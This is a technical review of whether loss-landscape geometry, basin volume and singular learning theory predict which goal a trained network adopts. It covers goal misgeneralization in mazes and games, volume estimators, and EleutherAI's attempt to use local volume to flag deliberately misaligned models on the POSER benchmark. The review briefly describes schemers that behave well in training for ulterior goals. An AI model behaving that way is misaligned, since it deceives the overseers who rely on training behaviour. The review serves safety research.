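# Basin volume, degeneracy and singular learning theory as predictors of which objectives training favors

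## How the same training data can fit several goals

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the network do well on a set of examples. Large networks have far more parameters than they need to fit the examples, so many different settings do well on them but can behave differently on any other input. One family of theories uses the geometry of the space of all settings to predict which one a training run will find. Some solutions have a larger volume, meaning that they fill more of that space. Some are more degenerate, meaning that the parameters can change in more directions around them while performance stays the same. Singular learning theory, a framework that Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, supplies the mathematics of degeneracy.

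Most of this work aimed to explain why trained networks predict well on new data. AI safety researchers have used the same tools to study which goals agents learn. Two agents can behave identically throughout training while one pursues the goal its designers intended and the other pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with it. If the geometry of the loss landscape predicts which solution training finds, it might also predict which of these goals the agent learns.

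### Parameters, loss and behavior

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights, and passes each coordinate of the result (a neuron) through a fixed nonlinear function. If we list all the weights as one vector $\theta$, a network with $d$ weights is a point in a $d$-dimensional parameter space. The training loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking small steps in the direction in which it falls fastest, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, so its path is noisy. In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, and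 training adjusts the weights to earn more reward.

A network's behavior depends on its parameters $\theta$ only through the function it computes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write this dependence as a parameter-function map $\mathcal{M}: \theta \mapsto f_\theta$ in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, taking the idea from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Many parameter settings map to the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*. The loss is constant along each of those directions, which is the simplest form of degeneracy.

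Two probability distributions over parameter space come up constantly. The prior describes which settings are likely before any data arrive, and in this literature it is usually the distribution, often a Gaussian, from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. The posterior is what Bayes' rule makes of the prior after $n$ examples:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(\theta)\, e^{-n L_n(\theta)},$$

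where $\varphi$ is the prior density and $L_n$ the average loss, read as minus the log-probability of the data. Settings that fit badly lose nearly all their weight as $n$ grows. Settings that fit equally well keep the proportions they had under the prior.

### Cheese in the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. If the cheese were always there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would produce the same steps and earn the same reward in every training maze, so training on more mazes of the same sort would never separate them. The two policies would behave differently only if the cheese were moved, when a mouse following the second would go to the empty corner instead of the cheese.

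A few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to rule out the corner policy. Training tolerates some shortfall in average reward, measured on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy that is optimal for the corner goal still counts as good enough. The theorem does not establish whether training would find that policy.

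The failure in the moved-cheese maze is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the best known, they trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They distinguish the intended objective (the coin) from the behavioral objective, the one the agent appears to optimize. Identifying the behavioral objective takes experiments, because "run right" and "run to the tall wall at the end" both explained what the agent did until further tests confirmed the first.

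*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behavior as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs in the new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. An agent that simply breaks does not qualify. For example, one agent got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers flipped its view upside down, which is a failure of capability. The definition also does not require an internal representation of a goal, or anything like a desire. This makes the volume argument easier to state, because one can sort policies by what they do in situations where the candidate goals require different behavior.

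The problem predates the work on agents. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. They trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Held-out scores stayed about the same, but scores on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary testing misses, varied from one training run to the next.

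The maze differs from cases where a misleading feature improves accuracy in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate predictor on that data had to use the ink. In the maze, the intended policy earns as much training reward as the unintended one, so the reward doesn't favor either.

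When several goals fit the training data equally well, which one an agent learns is not always random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in training favored color over shape. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes one well-fitting solution more likely than another, whether in the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure. The volume argument is a proposal about what that bias consists of.

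### Three meanings of "favored"

To say that networks favor the corner policy can mean three different things, and Mingard and colleagues define a probability for each.

The prior probability of a function $f$, $P(f)$, is the chance that an untrained network with weights drawn at random from the prior computes $f$. It equals the share of parameter space, weighted by the prior, that maps to $f$.

Now keep drawing, and discard every network that makes an error on the training set $S$. The chance that a surviving network computes $f$ is the posterior probability,

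$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S \text{ exactly, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For two functions that both fit, $P(S)$ cancels and the odds between them are just the prior odds. The data eliminate candidates and do nothing to rank the survivors.

Finally, the optimizer probability, $P_{\text{OPT}}(f \mid S)$, is the only one of these quantities that describes how networks are trained in practice. It is the chance that an optimizer ends at $f$ when it starts from randomly drawn weights and runs until the network fits $S$.

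A policy's chance of being drawn at random, its posterior probability and how often SGD finds it can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random draw in a million gives a corner policy, one in a hundred million gives a cheese policy, and nothing else fits the training mazes. A single random draw will almost certainly give neither. The posterior puts about 99 percent on the corner policy. SGD might still reach the cheese policy in 40 percent of runs, if the slopes of the loss lead there from that share of starting points.

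Mingard and colleagues describe the optimizer probability as a measure of a function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. A low-loss region is the set of parameters around a solution whose loss stays below a threshold. A small pit at the bottom of a wide valley has a tiny low-loss region but a large basin of attraction. Writers often use "basin" for both, which has caused a fair amount of confusion, because the size of a low-loss region predicts the outcome of training only if it correlates with the size of the basin of attraction. In 2020 Mingard and colleagues reported that the two sizes were roughly correlated. On small image and text tasks, how often SGD found a function correlated closely with an approximation of the function's posterior probability. This result gave the volume argument much of its early appeal.

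### The volume argument and the evidence it needs

Applied to goals, the argument has four premises.

1. Several solutions fit the training data about equally well.
2. These solutions occupy regions of parameter space that differ in size or degeneracy.
3. Training is more likely to land in a larger or more degenerate region.
4. The solutions that differ in size or degeneracy also differ in the goal they pursue in new situations.

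If all four hold, researchers could learn something about an agent's likely goal from the geometry of the training loss, before the agent meets any situation that would reveal that goal.

The safest of the four premises is that several solutions can fit the same training data, since examples are enough to establish it. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes one in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored under 53 percent on held-out examples, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary SGD on the same problem reached 98.5 percent.

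Whether the regions differ in size depends on what is measured. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define a network's local volume as the size, under a uniform or Gaussian distribution, of the neighborhood around it in which loss or behavior stays nearly the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a class of solutions can be large in total even if each member is small, provided there are enough of them. Comparing goals therefore requires the total volume for each goal. For "go to the corner", that is the sum over every region whose policy goes to the corner, and an estimate around one trained agent covers only one of those regions.

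Volume is also different from a count of possible behaviors. The same essay on counting arguments disputes the claim that training will probably produce schemers, systems that behave well in training as a means to some ulterior goal, because so many different goals would lead a system to do this. The essay argues that parallel reasoning gives an absurd result for four-digit addition. With a training set of 992 problems, the number of input-output tables that agree with the training set has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those tables are useless on other problems, yet networks trained on such a set generalize. This objection doesn't apply to the volume argument, which weights each function by the volume of parameter space that maps to it. Mingard and colleagues found that these weights can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The volume argument therefore can't treat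 an outcome as more likely just because more goals lead to it, and it requires a measurement of the volumes instead.

Testing the premise that training lands in larger regions requires comparing the results of many training runs with independent estimates of region size. The premise is usually called the volume hypothesis, though authors mean different things by it. Scherlis and Belrose mean that, apart from the loss itself, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces. They think the strongest form, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker form, in which volume determines which basin training ends in but not necessarily where in that basin it stops. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses the name for a claim about volume alone, that weight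 settings that generalize well fill a large share of the space of settings with zero training error. In the paper's small networks with two-valued weights, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contrasts low path dependence, where training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens early on, with high path dependence, where runs on the same data can end at very different models depending on which internal structures formed first. The speaker leaned slightly toward low path dependence but regarded both as real possibilities. A volume account fits low path dependence much better, because final volumes matter less under high path dependence.

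Most studies in this literature do not collect the evidence needed to link region size to goals. Experiments on volume usually score solutions by accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution, where both maze policies are perfect. Mingard and colleagues, for instance, define a function by its answers on a finite test set, so the two policies would count as one function if every maze in that set had its cheese in the corner. A direct test has to sort solutions by their behavior on inputs where the goals lead to different actions, and then compare the sizes of their regions, as defined by the training loss.

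It also has to establish which solution the difference favors. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) worry that a simple but misaligned solution could win out over a complex but aligned one, because a shortcut that satisfies most of a long specification may take fewer effective parameters than the whole of it. The shortcut can then dominate the posterior for a while even though it fits slightly worse, and the free energy of each region quantifies this tradeoff. The worry is reasonable, but they assumed the ranking of the two solutions and did not measure it. Levine says explicitly that nothing in singular learning theory guarantees that the solution it picks out is the intended behavior rather than a shortcut. In September 2026 he listed a simplified version of the coin game as an open problem, which is to find the probability that gradient descent learns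 "move right" when the level has one dimension and the network has two layers. For linear policies, there is a theorem that the answer depends on how the designer encodes the input, whatever the starting weights. For networks with a nonlinear layer only two neurons wide, he knew of no solution.

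## Measuring how much of parameter space a trained network occupies

The volume argument depends on the size of the region around each solution, which varies with how the region is defined. It can be defined as the nearby weight settings that also have low loss, those that produce the same behavior, or those from which training ends up in the same place.

### Low loss, similar behavior, same destination

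The measurement starts with one trained network, which Scherlis and Belrose call the anchor, with weights $\theta^*$. Networks in its low-loss region all have a loss below some cutoff, but they can achieve that low loss in different ways. For example, the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies could both lie inside one region.

Similar behavior is a stricter condition. Scherlis and Belrose measure how far a network's outputs drift from the anchor's with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate:

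$$C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x;\theta^*)\,\|\,f(x;\theta)\big)\right].$$

The KL region contains the settings near the anchor for which $C(\theta)$ stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$. The formula uses inputs $x$ but no labels, and its value depends on which inputs are used. If two policies always take the same steps when the cheese is in the corner but different steps when it is elsewhere, their divergence is zero over the first set of mazes and large over the second.

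Scherlis and Belrose used KL regions in their experiments because these are more compact than low-loss regions and always have their lowest point at the anchor. They treat KL regions as a proxy for low-loss regions because the two have closely related second derivatives. That seems reasonable to me near a good fit, but the volume argument about goals concerns the training loss, so their results apply to it only to the extent that KL regions approximate low-loss regions.

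Estimating the size of a solution's basin of attraction requires training runs from many random starting points. The share of runs that end at the solution is the estimate. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports experiments that ran an idealized gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, from 1,000 random starting points on data generated by a second small network. When the trained network had as many neurons as the network that generated the data, runs frequently got stuck at solutions with nonzero loss. With one extra neuron, nearly all runs reached zero loss.

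These basins can have very complicated shapes. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a four-weight network at a large learning rate from a fine grid of starting points. The basins of different outcomes remained interleaved at every magnification they tried. The chance that two starting points a distance $\varepsilon$ apart led to different outcomes scaled as $\varepsilon^{0.08}$, so halving that chance required points nearly 6,000 times closer together. In an image classifier trained on partly wrong labels, the exponent was zero to within 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Such a basin can still have a definite total size, which one can estimate by training from random starting points, but the neighborhood of any one starting point reveals little about that size.

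Low-loss and KL regions are much cheaper to measure, since one only has to perturb the anchor and run it.

### The ellipsoid formula

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first interesting term in the loss is quadratic:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\, (\theta-\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of curvature, and the eigenvalue $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. Walking a distance $x$ in that direction raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_i x^2$. If we tolerate an excess loss of $\epsilon$, we reach the edge at $R_i = \sqrt{2\epsilon/h_i}$. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with these radii, and its volume is

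$$V = \omega_d \prod_{i=1}^{d} R_i = \frac{\omega_d\,(2\epsilon)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}, \qquad \omega_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(1+d/2)},$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The introductory post *Hessian and Basin volume* works through this derivation and points out that only the determinant of $H$ distinguishes one minimum from another. The determinant is a product, so a small eigenvalue matters as much as a large one. Dividing any eigenvalue by 100 makes the volume ten times larger.

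If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Neural networks almost always have zero eigenvalues. Sometimes the volume really is infinite, even without the quadratic approximation. In the handwritten-digit data that Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels were zero in every validation image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behavior on those images.

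The usual remedy is to weight parameter space by a Gaussian prior. *Hessian and Basin volume* also softens the edge of the ellipsoid, which turns the calculation into an integral of two Gaussians. If each setting counts with weight $e^{-(L(\theta)-L(\theta^*))/\epsilon}$ and the prior has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is centered on the minimum, the integral is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2 h_i}{\epsilon}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

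A perfectly flat direction now contributes a factor of 1, and a steep one contributes about $\sqrt{\epsilon/h_i}/\sigma$, which depends on the curvature as before. Up to a constant, this is the old formula with $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ added to every eigenvalue. Real solutions lie away from the prior's center, which lowers the value further.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use the rectified linear function (ReLU), $\max(z,0)$. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Suppose a network has two layers of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and we replace them by $\alpha\theta_1$ and $\theta_2/\alpha$. The network still computes the same function, so it generalizes equally well. But the second derivatives with respect to the first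 layer are multiplied by $\alpha^{-2}$, and those with respect to the second by $\alpha^{2}$. If the Hessian is not zero to begin with, a suitable $\alpha$ therefore makes its largest eigenvalue as large as one likes, which turns a flat minimum into a sharp one that generalizes equally well.

The same rescaling makes the volume of every nontrivial minimum infinite. Applying it with larger and larger $\alpha$ to a small box around the minimum, inside the low-loss region, produces a series of copies of the box. If both layers have the same number of weights, the copies all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them can be spaced so that they never overlap. If the layers differ in size, the volume of a single copy can grow without limit. Raw volume therefore can't be used to rank these minima, because it is infinite for all of them. Dinh and colleagues add that a change of coordinates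 in parameter space can turn sharp minima into flat ones and back without changing any function the network computes. They conclude that geometry is informative only relative to a stated parametrization.

Fixing a prior partly solves this problem. The total prior probability is 1, so no region can have infinite probability. If we change coordinates and transform the prior to match, every set of networks keeps its probability. The prior probability of a function, as Mingard and colleagues define it, already includes all the rescaled networks that compute it.

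An estimate around a single anchor is less reliable. Two rescaled copies of a network compute the same function but lie at different distances from the prior's center, so the prior can weight the regions around them differently. There is also some freedom in choosing the prior. *Hessian and Basin volume* leaves open whether it should match the initial weights or the expected size of the final ones. Some proposed flatness measures correct for the rescaling of weights, but according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), other rescalings, such as those of single neurons, can still change the corrected values.

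### Measuring along random directions

Computing a determinant is impractical for a large network. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured distances instead. Let $u$ be a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let $r(u)$ be the distance from the anchor to the edge of the region in that direction. In polar coordinates, the volume is

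$$V = \int\!\!\int_0^{r(u)} r^{d-1}\,dr\,du = \omega_d\; \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[r(u)^d\right],$$

with the expectation over uniformly random directions. The estimator follows directly:

1. Draw a random direction $u$.
2. Move away from the anchor along $u$ and search for the distance at which the loss, or the KL divergence, crosses the cutoff.
3. Raise that distance to the $d$-th power.
4. Average over many directions and multiply by $\omega_d$.

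Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the regions around minima using 3,000 directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1. They compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones, whose training rewarded mistakes on held-out data. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both had perfect training accuracy, but they scored 97.1 percent and 28.2 percent on test images. The regions around minima that generalized well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around minima that generalized poorly.

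That gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because volume scales with the $d$-th power of width. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region whose radius is 9 percent longer in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. The exponent magnifies measurement errors just as much.

The errors mostly go in one direction. For an ellipsoid with radii $R_i$,

$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}.$$

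In high dimensions, a random direction is spread almost evenly over the axes, so each $u_i^2$ is about $1/d$ and nearly all measured distances are about the same. If half the radii are 1 and half are 100, the typical measured distance is about 1.4, because the short axes dominate the sum. But a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. With 1,000 dimensions, the volume estimate from a typical sample is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

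The missing volume lies in rare directions that line up unusually well with the long axes. Their values are large enough to make the average over all directions correct, but a sample of a few thousand directions will almost never include one. *Hessian and Basin volume* makes the related criticism that the method in practice tracks something close to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, when it should track their product.

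The estimator is unbiased but almost always too low. Scherlis and Belrose use Markov's inequality to bound the probability of overestimating: for any non-negative unbiased estimate $\hat V$, the probability that $\hat V$ is at least $k$ times the true volume is at most $1/k$. The chance of overshooting by 100 orders of magnitude is therefore at most $10^{-100}$, while undershooting by millions of orders of magnitude is routine. In practice, the estimate is a lower bound. This makes it hard to compare networks, because the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the difference between the true volumes. One network can appear smaller than another just because random sampling is less likely to find the directions in which its basin is long.

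### Aiming at the flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose propose improving the estimate with importance sampling, which draws more samples where the contributions are large and corrects for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ that stretches the flat directions, giving $v = Pu$. They measure the distance $r$ to the edge along $v$ and average $r^d/|v|^d$ instead of $r^d$. The matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, has determinant 1, so it preserves volume. The method is equivalent to measuring the region in new coordinates where it is rounder. For an exact ellipsoid, taking $P$ proportional to $H^{-1/2}$ makes the region a ball in these coordinates, so every sample gives the right answer.

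Large networks need a preconditioner that takes less compute. The optimizer Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and Scherlis and Belrose use those averages as a rough guide to curvature. To avoid infinite volumes, they replace the $d$-th power with an integral of the Gaussian prior along the ray. Because overestimates are so unlikely, they could choose the preconditioner that gave the largest volume.

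They tested three networks, with a default KL tolerance of 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

- a network with 4,810 parameters trained on handwritten digits;
- ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs;
- Pythia 31M, a small language model.

On the digit network, preconditioning with either the diagonal of the Hessian or Adam's squared gradients raised the estimate substantially. The full Hessian should have been ideal, but it gave results close to those with no preconditioner. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and had no firm explanation. The result suggests that the regions are quite far from ellipsoidal at the distances that matter. On ConvNeXt without preconditioning, one outlying sample determined the whole estimate, as the theory predicts.

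For Pythia 31M, they put the probability of drawing an equivalent network from the initialization distribution at about

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is a prior probability, not the chance that training produces such a network.

Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly, at a roughly exponential rate. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a poisoned version of ConvNeXt, using the method of Huang and colleagues. It had a larger local volume than the ordinary version for much of training but finished with a smaller one. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and the poisoning images also diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the early phase as the poison holding back learning, and the later phase as overfitting.

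They repeated the ConvNeXt measurement on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably, and could still tell the poisoned one apart. This is the most encouraging result for detecting a hidden difference in goals from geometry measured on training data alone. But the poisoned network had to fit many extra wrong answers. A corner-seeking mouse doesn't have to memorize anything, so there is no obvious reason for its region to be smaller.

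*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) instead examines all the directions at one fixed distance from a trained network. Only a small set of these directions may keep the loss low, so uniform sampling can miss most of the low-loss settings. The paper uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that moves a population of samples step by step toward the settings with the most statistical weight.

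### Volume as a number of bits

A region's volume under a prior is a probability, which can be converted to a description length. If the region holds a fraction $V$ of the prior, $-\log_2 V$ bits are enough to single it out, so a region with 1/1,024 of the prior takes 10 bits. A goal that takes 20 fewer bits to specify than another has about a million times the volume.

The principle of minimum description length applies this to learning. It favors the model that gives the shortest total message when a sender transmits first the model and then the data, encoded with the model's predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build such a code for neural networks. Their sender doesn't transmit exact weights. The sender picks one of a finite list of reference networks, and the cost of naming it is

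$$\log \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V(\epsilon)},$$

where $W$ is the whole parameter space and $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of the settings that match the reference network to within $\epsilon$. A looser tolerance makes the network cheaper to name but the data more expensive to encode. With $n$ examples, the best compromise is a tolerance proportional to $1/n$, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ determines how fast the cost of naming the network then grows with $n$.

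Simplicity in this sense depends on the architecture and the prior. A function is simple if a given network has many ways to compute it, whether or not a person would find it simple.

In these units, the estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than it would take to store each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. Part of the excess may arise because the estimator usually underestimates volume, and part because the prior, the initialization Gaussian, is an inefficient code for weights that training has moved far from it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much information the network contains. Comparisons between similar networks are more useful than the absolute value, as long as the errors are also similar.

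### What straight lines from the anchor miss

Random-direction methods measure only a star-shaped region, which includes a point only if loss stays low along the whole straight line from the anchor to that point. If a low-loss valley curves, the estimate includes the stretch near the anchor but omits the part beyond the bend. It also omits separate regions whose networks compute the same function, such as those produced by reordering the neurons.

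Measuring only the star-shaped part of a low-loss region can leave out most of its volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives an example with two weights, where the model's output depends only on their product, $w_1 w_2$. If the target product is 1 and any value between 0.8 and 1.2 gives an acceptably low loss, the low-loss region is a curved strip of infinite length and area, but its star-shaped part has an area of only about 0.68.

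That area is the same wherever the anchor lies on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply to the star-shaped volume here. Fan and colleagues leave open whether this holds in higher dimensions. For raw volume it generally doesn't, because rescaling two layers keeps straight lines straight and multiplies all volumes by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. The star-shaped volume is therefore unchanged only if the layers have equally many weights. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues reduce the problem by scaling the random steps in each layer to the size of its weights.

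They also defend local measurements. A connected low-loss region can contain networks with very different test performance, so its total volume may give little information about any one of them. The same would hold for goals. If a low-loss valley runs from a cheese-seeking policy to a corner-seeking one, its total volume can't be assigned to either goal, but a local estimate at least measures the region around a known policy. However, if one goal's solutions lie in straighter valleys than the other's, local estimates would favor that goal even if the total volumes were equal.

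### Volumes shrink as data accumulate

Earlier experiments had mostly compared good networks with deliberately spoiled ones. Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correct data. A network trained on all 60,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, also fits any 60 of them. They could therefore measure the size of its region using the loss on those 60 alone, and compare it with the region of a network trained only on those 60. They used 500 random directions per network and usually a loss cutoff of 0.1.

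In the small dataset's loss landscape, the network trained on little data occupied a larger region than networks trained on more, but it generalized much worse. The standard MNIST network scored 97.7 percent on test images after training on the full set and 67.5 percent after training on a thousandth of it. The small dataset's landscape therefore contained better solutions, but they occupied less space. Each additional batch of data shrank the regions of networks that had not trained on it, often to nothing, until the better solutions had the largest remaining regions.

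On image tasks, the longest radius they measured around a trained network followed a power law in the number of training examples $D$,

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{a},$$

with $a$ about $-0.18$ for the standard MNIST network. Over a thousandfold increase in data, the radius falls to about 28 percent of its starting value. The exponent changes a lot with the method. It was $-0.26$ with a lower loss cutoff and $-0.09$ without the layer-by-layer scaling, so the existence of a trend is more believable than any particular value.

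Two other tasks did not fit the pattern. In separating two spirals of points and in arithmetic modulo 97, the networks that training found sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues explain this with their earlier point that many small regions can take up more space in total than a few large ones. But they didn't count the regions, and without a count this could explain almost any result. They also point out that the differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds, which seems to me the safer explanation.

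Modular arithmetic also gave the clearest case of a generalizing solution with a small region. Networks on this task show grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fit its training data and then climbs steeply. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over the training data, the training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the local volume shrank steadily. This contrasts with the poisoned networks, which had suggested that a small region is a sign of a bad solution. Even if volume predicts what training finds, the largest region may not hold the intended solution.

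### Attempts to use local volume

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their estimator, tried to use it to study inductive bias in untrained networks. Earlier work had reported that deeper networks and larger weights give more complex functions, which should have smaller local volumes. The researchers varied the depth, weight scale and nonlinear function, with 100 random seeds per setup, and didn't find this pattern. They then trained networks on modular addition. Training generally lowered the volume, as before, but the volume didn't predict which networks would learn well. Networks with two common nonlinear functions, ReLU and GELU, had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked.

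A follow-up from EleutherAI addressed the question of goals more directly, using POSER, a benchmark for telling aligned language models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The hypothesis was that strategic reasoning might make a model more fragile, so small random changes to its weights would alter its behavior more. On average, the misaligned models' behavior changed slightly less than the aligned models' did, and the size of the change was a mediocre guide to which models were misaligned, whether a larger or a smaller change was taken as the sign. Adding noise to the models' internal activations, the method from the original POSER work, did separate the two groups.

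The group also tried to detect individual inputs on which a model was behaving abnormally, by treating a small local volume as a warning sign. This method scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing and the 0.76 reached by the best of the other methods. These tests evaluate local volume as a detector, and a measure could fail at that and still predict which solutions training finds. But someone trying to identify a trained model's goal would want a detector. After these results, EleutherAI had no plans to continue the research, and its researchers turned to studying how changes in the training data affect a model's behavior.

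## Whether gradient descent finds what random sampling would find

The volume argument assumes that training is more likely to end in larger regions. To test this, researchers draw network weights at random, keep only the draws that fit the training data, and compare them with networks trained on the same data. By definition, the random draws land in each region in proportion to its volume. If trained networks behave like the random ones, volume is enough to predict what training finds; otherwise, the optimizer has a bias that volume doesn't account for.

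Random sampling takes a great deal of compute because a random draw almost never fits a training set of realistic size. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from how researchers work around this.

### Matching individual functions

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped each run as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They did a million runs from fresh starting weights and recorded each trained network's answers on the same 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if all 100 answers agreed, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

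Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches that of a randomly initialized network when its layers are infinitely wide. They conditioned this distribution on the training images and drew a million samples from the resulting approximate posterior.

The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under both SGD and the approximate posterior. For each of these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of only about $10^{-30}$. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the approximate posterior.

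This result warrants caution for two reasons. Mingard and colleagues compared their trained network with an idealized, infinitely wide version of it. They also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability was close to a product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. Any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same hard images would then also give similar probabilities to whole functions, so the match is less surprising than a choice among $10^{30}$ candidates suggests.

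### Drawing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced the approximation with actual random draws. Their "guess and check" procedure picks every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training set, and starts again unless every answer is right. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of images from 2 to 32 training examples. Coin flips would label 32 images correctly about once in four billion tries, which made much larger training sets impractical.

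In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues note that the same network can fit its training images perfectly and get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks they found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this, arguing that almost any method of finding a solution will find a good one.

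The match held only between networks with similar training loss. Networks that classify every training image correctly can still differ in loss, because loss also depends on how confidently they give the right answers. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size, sorted the networks into bins by loss, and compared them within each bin. According to the slides, SGD would have done much better without the bins, because most of the random solutions had higher losses.

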